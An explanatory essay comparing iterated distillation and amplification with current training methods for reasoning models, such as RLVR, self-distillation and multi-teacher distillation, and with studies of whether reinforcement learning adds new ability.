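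The largest example so far comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of a model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One copy led, with instructions to divide the work among the other 999. A proof checker could verify each piece separately, so this division of work is about as close as anyone has come to the independently checkable questions of IDA.

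Even so, the team differed from an HCH tree. The helpers shared a database of tasks, notes and finished work, and people had supplied 59 intermediate milestones and 47 proved lemmas. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and stumble when they work as long-lived peers. In HCH, all exchanges are of the first kind.

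### How much model size does thinking replace?

Researchers measure the trade between training and thinking in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the Forethought paper, Ord suggested a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and inference here means test-time compute. Ord's rule treats a tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. He based it on earlier estimates, one of them from board games, that ranged from 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations gets 100 times the usual inference, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 2 = 25.4. The model should then perform like one trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 times as many. With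 10,000 times the inference, the exponent is 26.8, which Ord rounds to 27.

In an early comparison using language models, Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra test-time compute could beat one about 14 times larger on competition mathematics, if the small model already solved such questions some of the time. The extra compute helped very little on the hardest questions. The writer Gwern, in a January 2025 comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, thought the study was a poor guide to the long run because it compared fixed models on average performance, while most of the economic value lies in the hardest problems and developers keep training new models.

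A newer estimate agrees closely with Ord's rule. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published results for many models during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Models trained with one order of magnitude less compute needed about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to match the others, so each order of magnitude of inference replaces about 0.71 orders of training. This precision is doubtful, though. In the paper's example, on graduate-level science questions, the less-trained models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the others' results with 111,300, a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Tokens also aren't the same as computation, since a larger model usually does more work on each one. The models also differed in more than their training compute.

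The gain from each additional token also varies with the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark.

Developers can plan for the trade. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that developers who expect to draw many samples from a model should make it smaller and train it on more data than the usual formulas recommend. Better models also need less thinking to reach the same score. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December.

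### Why the gains flatten

Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in models from every period studied. Newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching it, but models with more training scored higher at any number of tokens.

One cause is that additional attempts start to repeat earlier ones. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), more computation helps when it produces different, relevant lines of reasoning and there is a reliable way to choose among them. A larger batch also contains more wrong answers that look convincing, which is a problem without a reliable judge. Models can also abandon correct answers during long chains of reasoning, as *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found by tracking how their answers changed. Extra thinking began to do harm sooner on easy problems than on hard ones.

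Search also runs into exponential growth. If every step offers ten plausible choices, 100 times more computation lets a program look only two steps further ahead. If a better model can narrow the choices to two, the same increase lets it look more than six steps further. Gwern made this point about chess, which computers would have solved in the 1960s if searching more positions had been enough. He wrote that search improves a score immediately but "asymptotes hard", after which further gains require a smarter model to guide it.

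IDA allowed for a limit on how much longer thinking helps, since each round of amplification needed to bring only a modest improvement. Thinking for longer does not by itself change the model, so a plateau in the gains from test-time compute is a reason to doubt that endless thinking would keep helping, but it does not settle whether repeated rounds of amplification and distillation would also stall.

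### Wei Dai's question

Companies rely heavily on RLVR, which checks a model's answers from outside. They could run IDA's loop without any outside check if a language model could improve without limit by reasoning. By May 2026, Wei Dai had asked on an AI safety forum what to make of this. He observed that language models had trained on nearly everything people have written and still didn't seem to reason well enough for iterated amplification to make them arbitrarily capable.

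He saw three possible causes. Language models might have a defect in their architecture or training. Human reasoning might be flawed, in which case HCH was never going to work. Or reasoning itself might be limited, so that no reasoner could keep improving just by repeating the process. Either of the last two would undermine a premise of IDA's safety argument, that some people, given enough time and help, could extend their abilities without limit.

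One reply was that language models do have a defect, probably a fixable one, but that HCH also lacks evidence to reason from. Reasoning can draw out what known facts imply, but it can't supply facts that nobody has collected, like the height of the Eiffel Tower in Christiano's example. Observing something often takes far less effort than working it out. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until even a perfect reasoner can't make a useful forecast.

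*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of thinking, gives this reply some support. Moving models from medium to high effort raised logical reasoning scores by 0.26 points on the benchmark's scale and quantitative reasoning scores by 0.22. World knowledge scores rose by only about half as much. But scores on spatial and intuitive tasks rose just as little, and missing facts are a less obvious explanation for those small gains.

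Missing evidence also can't explain why companies use RLVR for mathematics, one of its main applications. The axioms and definitions already contain what a proof needs, so an ideal reasoner wouldn't need an answer key. Real models make mistakes and don't reliably notice them, and a verifier keeps many of those mistakes out of the next round of training. So for mathematics, the most likely cause on Dai's list is the language model. Human mathematicians have extended their subject for centuries largely by thinking, though they also check each other's proofs.

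The same reply questioned the contrast between RLVR and amplification, arguing that much of RLVR consists of letting a model take a long time to work something out and then training it to get there faster, which is the central idea of IDA's loop. Another participant agreed but pointed out that the model first needs some sense of which paths are worth trying. Existing examples in mathematics and programming can teach it that within the human range and somewhat beyond, but the participant expected this approach to stop working eventually. A further reply said this was because a model's weights don't change as it writes, whereas people who think about a problem for a long time build up intuitions about it. HCH has a similar weakness by design, since every member of the tree starts afresh.

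Ord has argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought. Epoch AI largely agrees but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. If so, thinking for longer was not a full substitute for training on checked answers (RLVR), at least for those models. This doesn't settle whether reasoning has a ceiling. Neither does companies' use of RLVR, since they would choose it even if pure amplification worked, as long as RLVR was cheaper.

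### Copies working on parts

The first of IDA's five features is that the extra effort consists of calls to copies of the current model, each working on part of the question. An ordinary reasoning model doesn't have this feature. Drawing many samples uses copies but doesn't divide the question, and search divides the solution into steps that aren't self-contained. Delegation has the feature fully when the helpers are copies of the model that delegates to them.

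Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now offer delegation as a standard option. But in a comparison that Gandhi and colleagues published in May 2026, these tools and most of the other systems delegated only one level deep. The helpers can work in parallel, each with a fresh memory. Still, by Yang and colleagues' theorem, a system with one level of delegation can solve no more problems than a single model that manages its memory as well as possible. Only deeper trees of delegation provide the additional power that HCH was meant to have.

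## How are models trained on the results of their own extra effort?

Thinking for longer doesn't change a model's weights, so IDA followed each round of amplification with distillation. AI companies now do something similar when they train reasoning models, and several have published enough detail to compare their methods with IDA.

### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest case comes from the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, had a neural network that looked at a board position, gave each possible move a probability and estimated the chance of winning. In his paper for Forethought, Ord calls the starting network M₀ and describes the training as a cycle:

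1. Two copies of M₀ play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, calling M₀ thousands of times to judge which ones are worth following.
2. The network trains on the results. Its move probabilities shift towards those the search arrived at, and its estimate of who is winning shifts towards who actually won. The retrained network is M₁.
3. Two copies of M₁ play the next games. The search now has a better guide and finds better moves, and M₂ learns from those.

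Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration has the same structure, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. M₁ is a fast model in IDA's sense because it immediately produces something close to what M₀ needed thousands of calls to find.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached the ratings given earlier, 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. These ratings imply that AlphaGo Zero would lose to AlphaGo Lee about once in 4,000 games with search, and would win about once in 50 games without it.

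By then the network had stopped getting noticeably better at predicting the search. Search still raised its rating by 2,130 points, but further distillation could no longer capture any of that gain. In the notation from Nguyen's explainer, the loss d had become as large as the gain a.

Unlike board games, most requests to language models have no list of legal moves to search and no rules that decide who won, so researchers had to find other forms of extra effort and other ways to identify good results.

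### Keeping the reasoning that worked

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They also trained it on this reasoning, with the hint removed, which brought harder problems into the training set.

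The improved model wrote the solutions for the next round. To avoid overfitting, Zelikman and colleagues trained the original model on them each time, not the latest one. A collection of solutions passed from round to round, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept training the same network.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning. RLVR repeats a similar cycle in much smaller steps and may go over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

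Each of these steps contains a small round of amplification and distillation. For example, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training with 16 attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, 16 attempts will include a correct solution about 88 per cent of the time, and a verifier can pick it out. Training on the accepted attempts raises the success rate of a single attempt from 12.5 per cent, bringing it closer to the 88 per cent reached with 16.

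### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek combined these methods in R1, which it released in January 2025. The podcast episode Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* goes through the stages:

1. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The result was R1-Zero.
2. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, filtered them and used them as examples to give a new copy of the base model a better start.
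3. It trained that copy with more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
4. It sampled many solutions from the resulting model, discarded the bad ones and trained the base model on the rest, together with examples of other tasks.
5. A final round of reinforcement learning, on reasoning and general tasks, produced R1.
6. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's solutions.

In DeepSeek-R1, the extra effort is reinforcement learning followed by repeated sampling, and the distillation target is the text of the solutions that pass a filter. An earlier model is then trained on this text, as in STaR. DeepSeek did roughly two rounds of this and then stopped. The smaller distilled models were a by-product, since nothing they learned was used to train R1.

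Timbers, who worked on open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, described the method as more of an industrial process than an elegant research recipe. Developers train a model, get what they can out of it, and use that to train the next one.

### Gwern's argument about o1

In the same month, Gwern argued that OpenAI was probably doing this on a larger scale. He thought much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor, o3, rather than to serve customers. When o1 solved a hard problem, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from the transcript and train the next model on the clean version. That model would go more directly to the solution, leaving it more time for harder problems.

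Gwern concluded that most of the computation would go into searching for solutions, because training on them takes much less. He thought a company might keep its strongest models private and sell smaller ones trained on their results, so outsiders might never see the stages in between. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, when it could have used the computation to train o3.

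Gwern inferred all this from outside OpenAI, based on the speed of improvement between models, optimistic remarks by the company's employees, and what he knew of AlphaGo Zero. He acknowledged that o1's kind of training might raise scores once and then stop helping. A commenter asked where the feedback would come from for tasks such as summarising a book, which can't be won or lost like a game.

Other companies have since documented similar practices. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi started its model's later training with millions of examples whose answers came from its own specialised models. This makes Gwern's account of OpenAI more plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm it.

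### One model as teacher and student

Accepting or rejecting a whole answer gives little information about where it went wrong. If a long solution fails, RLVR makes all of it less likely, including the correct steps.

Training can instead compare a model with a teacher at every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a small model that answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan with plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher, a larger model that can solve the problem, assigns a probability to each token of this solution. It gives low probabilities to the phrases that lead the solution astray, so training penalizes those phrases most. The wrong answer at the end gets almost no penalty, because it follows from the text before it.

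In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but it sees extra information along with the question, such as an instruction, a worked example or a comment on the student's first attempt. Training teaches the student to answer from the question alone as it would have answered with that information. STaR used an early version of this idea when it gave the model the correct answer as a hint.

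Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied how this affects a model's safety and set out two forms of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the on-policy form, the student writes the answer:

L_on = E[ Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, hₜ) ‖ sg[π_θ(· | x, f, hₜ)] ) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

In the off-policy form, the teacher writes it:

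L_off = E[ Σₜ KL( sg[π_θ(· | x, f, hₜ)] ‖ π_θ(· | x, hₜ) ) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x, f)

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the answer, a sequence of tokens, and hₜ is the part of y that comes before token t.
- π_θ is the model with weights θ. π_θ(· | x, hₜ) stands for the probabilities it gives to every possible next token after reading x and hₜ. Adding f gives the teacher's probabilities.
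- KL(P ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It equals the sum of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens v, and it is zero when P and Q agree.
- Σₜ adds up the divergences at all positions in the answer, and E averages over many sampled answers.
- sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the training procedure to treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore f.

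Suppose the student gives "four" and "five" a probability of 50 per cent each as the next token, while the teacher, whose input includes f, gives "four" 90 per cent and "five" 10 per cent. The on-policy divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The off-policy divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The on-policy form mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, while the off-policy form mainly penalises it for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

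It also matters whether a student model trains on answers written by its teacher (off-policy) or by itself (on-policy). Thinking Machines compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into the positions a beginner faces. A student trained this way may make an early mistake that its teacher would never make, and its training won't have shown it how to continue. On-policy training is more like having a coach grade each of the student's own moves.

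After each step, the weights change by a small amount:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η × (average gradient of the loss)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The updated model then acts as both student and teacher, so a new round starts after every step, whereas each round in R1 took a whole stage of training.

### Extra information or extra effort?

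Whether self-distillation counts as amplification depends on f, the information given to the teacher. If f is an answer key or a person's correction, the teacher does better because it has more information, without any extra effort.

*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher notes drawn largely from the model's own earlier work. The model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier checks which attempts succeeded. The model then writes down strategies from its successes and lessons from its failures, and periodically looks for patterns across related problems. Only the teacher reads these notes, so the student has to absorb them into its weights, and the finished model works without them. Liu and colleagues also tried freezing either the notes or the model during training, and both variants scored more than 10 per cent lower than the full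 method on science questions.

In another method, the teacher computes for longer than the student but gets no extra information. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses looped language models, which send each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one. The student's prediction comes after two passes and the teacher's after four, and training pulls the two-pass prediction towards the four-pass one. Since both use the same weights, training also changes the four-pass prediction, which becomes the target for the next step.

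The original 2.6-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5 per cent on three years of the AIME competition. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised this to 56.6. Learning from a fixed copy of the four-pass teacher raised it to 59.4, and letting the teacher improve along with the student raised it to 62.4. Training with the teacher used mathematics problems but no answer key. It is the closest published match to IDA's loop in one respect, because the teacher's only advantage over the student is more computation. But Wang and colleagues tested it only on small models with this unusual design, and no human judgement guides the process.

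### Many teachers for one student

The most prominent new method of 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. It addresses a practical problem. When developers use reinforcement learning to train one model on mathematics, programming and web research together, gains in one subject can come at the expense of another. Xiaomi's solution for MiMo-V2-Flash had three stages:

1. Train a general model on examples of good answers.
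2. Make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning on one subject, such as mathematics, coding or safety. These are the teachers.
3. Let the student answer questions from all subjects, and send each answer to a suitable teacher. The teacher assigns a probability to every token, and the student trains on the comparison.

For the token yₜ, the training signal is:

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, hₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ | x, hₜ)

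If the student gave a token a 50 per cent probability and the teacher gives it 90, the signal is ln(0.9/0.5), or about +0.59, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 5 per cent, the signal is about −2.3, and the token becomes less likely. The method is the same as in on-policy self-distillation, except that the teacher's advantage comes from separate training rather than extra information in its prompt.

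MiMo-V2-Flash acquired most of its teachers' skills. On the 2025 AIME, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 per cent, slightly above its teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below its teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, well below its teacher's 51.7.

Xiaomi also added a reward for the final result to the teacher's signal. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the successor model MiMo-V2.5 uses such a reward so that no single teacher limits how good the student can become. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without this reward, where the probabilities of twelve teachers make up the entire signal.

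DeepSeek moved towards this method in stages. Interconnects reports that in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists for its V3.2 model, trained a general model on their answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on all subjects together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing that last stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The student had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and learned from their probabilities for every possible next token, not just for the token it had written.

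NVIDIA used two rounds of distillation to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. It distilled more than ten teachers into a student, trained new teachers starting from that student, and then distilled the new teachers and some of the old ones into the final model. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a second round on a smaller model, using a scale where 0 is the original student's level and 1 is the first teachers' level. The student reached 0.937 after one round. New teachers trained from it reached 1.030, and the student distilled from them reached 0.986. The second round covered only mathematics and instruction following, and one repetition can't show how long such gains would continue.

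Further distillation doesn't always improve a model, even within a round. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell.

Not every developer uses MOPD. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has three specialists, but a general model learns from their written solutions and then goes through more reinforcement learning, which is closer to R1's training. Interconnects also lists Kimi K2.5 among the 2026 models whose developers don't mention MOPD.

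The comparison with IDA is indirect because amplification leaves a model's weights unchanged, whereas the MOPD teachers improved through training that changed their weights. The amplification happens earlier, when each future teacher makes many attempts at a problem and a verifier or judging model picks out the good ones. The teachers have already learned from the results when the student's training begins. MOPD then combines several improved models into one, which IDA didn't need to do because it improved a single model throughout.

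The developers' reasons were also different. Interconnects points out that separate teams can work on separate teachers at the same time, and Ma and colleagues add that a failed run affects only one subject. Safety becomes one speciality among several, whereas in IDA the overseer's judgement was supposed to shape everything the model learned. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, NVIDIA's "alignment teacher" had a 30 per cent share of the training mixture.

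### Teachers from outside

Distillation from someone else's stronger model is an inexpensive way to catch up, but it is a different process, because the student's progress doesn't produce a better teacher. R1's smaller relatives are an example. Thinking Machines reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B model scored 69.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME after training on 800,000 of R1's answers.

A stronger teacher from outside can do harm. Ma and colleagues' student model scored 54.5 per cent on the 2026 AIME before training and 65.3 per cent after training with a mathematics teacher made from a copy of itself. When they used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, as the teacher instead, the student ended at 51.6 per cent, and with another version of the loss it ended below 1 per cent. The larger model's style of reasoning differed so much from the student's that it gave low probabilities to most of what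 the student wrote, so the student learned mainly what to avoid.

Using a teacher similar to the student can overcome this. Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 solutions by another reasoning model, which brought it to 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the same base model, then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps.

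Developers therefore have a technical reason to build each teacher from the student model it will train. IDA also required this, but so that each overseer would inherit its alignment from the previous one.

In practice, many models learn from both kinds of teacher. Before its two rounds of MOPD, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had already trained on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and other companies' systems. Timbers suspects that Chinese developers also combine their own specialists with distillation from leading closed models. Nemotron 3 Ultra therefore first imitated other companies' models, including whatever habits they had picked up, whereas IDA's starting model, A[0], imitated a careful person.

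### Is the new model faster?

IDA's fourth feature was that a fast model learns to reproduce the result of the slow process, and the next round starts from that model. The table shows how each loop works and what the new model no longer needs.

| Loop | Extra effort | What the new model learns to match | Start of the next round | What the new model can do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Tree search guided by the network | The search's move probabilities and the results of games | The retrained network | Most of the search |
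| STaR | Written reasoning, with hints and a filter | Solutions that reach the right answer | The original model, with new solutions | The hints and the filter |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling | Solutions that pass the filter | The base model, with new solutions | Repeated attempts |
| Self-distillation | Extra information in the prompt | The informed model's next-token probabilities | The updated model, after every step | The extra information |
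| Wang and colleagues' looped models | Two more passes through the layers | Next-token probabilities after four passes | The updated model, after every step | Part of the benefit of the extra passes |
| MOPD | Reinforcement learning on separate subjects | Each teacher's next-token probabilities | New teachers made from the student | Separate specialists |

All six train a model on better results than it could reliably produce before, and most get those results from the model itself or close relatives. To that extent, the fourth feature has become ordinary practice. The repetition is less complete, because although self-distillation and RLVR return to the updated model after every step, the larger cycles in published recipes run only once or twice. STaR and R1 train an older model on the new results, so the data carries over to the next round instead of the updated model.

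The match is weakest on speed. AlphaGo Zero's network could play a strong move without any search. Reasoning models learn to succeed in one attempt where they used to need many, but that attempt still includes a long chain of thought, which the student in STaR, R1 or MOPD learns to write. DeepSeek-V4 has three separate modes, with no thinking, some thinking or as much as possible, and DeepSeek trained different specialists for different amounts of thinking.

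IDA's loop could approximate a tree of 1,111 answers because each assistant gave in one step what had previously taken eleven. If every assistant had to write out the reasoning of all those below it, the loop would need as much computation as the full tree.

Some training shortens the thinking. NVIDIA cut the reasoning in some of its examples to random lengths and left the answers unchanged, so that Nemotron 3 Ultra would learn to reach the same answer with less reasoning. Gwern suggested removing dead ends from o1's transcripts, which would have a similar effect. These methods are closer to what Christiano and Ord had in mind, but they are refinements in the published recipes, where the main goal is still a model that makes better use of a long chain of thought.

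## Does each round add ability or only make existing ability cheaper?

Each round of IDA was supposed to give the overseer better assistants, so that together they could do things the previous team couldn't. Training that lets a model succeed in one attempt instead of sixteen makes it cheaper to use, but may not let it solve anything new. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or only makes existing ability cheaper to use. In 2026, two groups tested this more directly by amplifying a model, training it on the results and then amplifying it again.

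### One try and many tries

Pass@1 is a model's chance of solving a problem in one try, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then for a single problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models on three questions. The first solves each question half the time, so its pass@1 is 50 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. The second solves each of the first two questions 90 per cent of the time and the third only 0.3 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is higher, at 60 per cent, but its pass@256 is 85 per cent, because it has a 54 per cent chance of solving the third question in 256 tries. Training that turned the first model into the second would raise pass@1 and lower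 pass@256.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k tries is right. It is an upper limit on what repeated sampling can achieve, because reaching it would take a perfect judge to pick out the right try. It also can't prove that a problem is beyond a model. If 256 tries all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the model's success rate on that problem is below 1.2 per cent.

### The 2025 dispute

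Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, giving them up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

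More training widened the gap. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on its training problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3. A trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and the original model solved those 19 and four more.

Lucky guesses could explain this, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They saw much the same pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

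On an AI safety forum, a commenter argued that RLVR was therefore not real amplification and that nobody could build an IDA loop on it. The commenter had expected developers to have reasoning models work out how to carry out tasks and then distil the best actions into agents, but now thought this less likely because the tasks might need skills that the original model lacked. The commenter considered AlphaZero as a possible counterexample but decided it was too different, because it could discover new strategies by playing against itself. The commenter later added that the study had used much smaller models than those that had gained most from RLVR.

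Distillation only requires a model to learn to do in one try what it used to do in sixteen, so the forum argument sets too high a standard for the training step. The loop stalls if sixteen tries by the new model are no better than sixteen by the old one. The study suggests that this happens with many tries and a perfect judge. The result can be different with an imperfect judge, such as a majority vote. Kim and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each test question 256 times and took the most common answer. RLVR made correct answers common enough to win more of the votes, which raised accuracy from 72.0 to 80.8 per cent, although pass@256 slipped from 97.2 to 97.0 per cent.

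Kim and colleagues also looked at which questions the model improved on. Of the 78 test questions that the original model got right in 65 to 128 of its 256 tries, 65 moved into a higher band after training. Of the 18 that it got right one to four times, 11 stayed in the same band and three dropped to zero. This happens because RLVR usually makes only about eight attempts at a question and has nothing to reinforce when they all fail. The easier questions therefore determine how the weights change, sometimes at the expense of the harder ones.

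Kim and colleagues then asked why distillation from a stronger model does better. DeepSeek had trained a small model on 800,000 of R1's answers, and its pass@256 on the 2025 AIME was 70.0 per cent, compared with 56.7 before that training. Kim and colleagues trained their own version on another strong model's answers, but only to questions that the small model could already solve at least once in 256 tries. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 60 to 68 per cent, but pass@256 didn't improve, and the success rate on seven of the 18 hard questions dropped to zero. They concluded that capability grows only when the teacher brings new knowledge, and that learning its style of reasoning isn't enough.

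The measurements support this only in part. Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000 answers, less than 4% of the number DeepSeek used, and deliberately left out the hardest questions. The amount and difficulty of the training could explain the gap just as well as new knowledge does.

### New ability after broader training

Some later work supports the 2025 study. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers correctly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

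But an overall fall in pass@k can hide gains on individual problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable.

Chen and colleagues blame the choice of practice problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers on a few solutions. Standard training consists mostly of practice on such problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

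When the researchers gave most weight to problems with few or no successes, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME reached 63.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the original model, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks the gain was at most 0.4 points. The results are therefore better evidence that RLVR needn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that it greatly widens that range.

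Training rounds can add more ability when they include a little outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each round began with 256 tries per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, followed by reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to its new level. On average, pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than in the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Twenty solutions a round can't contain much mathematics, so they probably helped mainly by giving reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

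Other experiments test whether a model can combine skills it already has, which is closer to the way IDA was meant to extend ability. Their results conflict:

- *Composition-RL* trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. According to *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model then solved 69.4 per cent of three-problem chains, against 40.3 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning.
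- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and to build solutions with unfamiliar structures.
- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69 per cent. They usually failed on problems that needed two of the skills together, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.
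- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen some two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five. A model that had the same individual skills but had seen no combined examples didn't improve at all.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. What reinforcement learning can add depends on whether the model can do each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. If it does both, training makes it succeed more reliably. If it knows the steps but never puts them together, it earns no reward, and a few worked examples may be enough to get it started. If it lacks the steps, someone has to teach it those first. Qu tested the idea on artificial tasks with three small language models and found that reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered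 every step.

In 2026, reasoning systems went well beyond these test problems. They proved results that had been open for decades, and the agents described earlier wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These results make it hard to believe that a trained model can do only what its base model could do in a few hundred tries. They don't isolate the effect of RLVR, though, because the systems also had larger base models, proof checkers and teams of agents.

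Simple arithmetic shows how the small experiments and the large achievements can be consistent. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a base model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. The model then completes the proof about once in 38,000 tries, so the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is less than 1 per cent. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99 per cent, a single try succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now complete a proof that was practically out of reach. Whether training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable therefore depends on the length of the task as well as on the training.

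### Amplifying the trained model again

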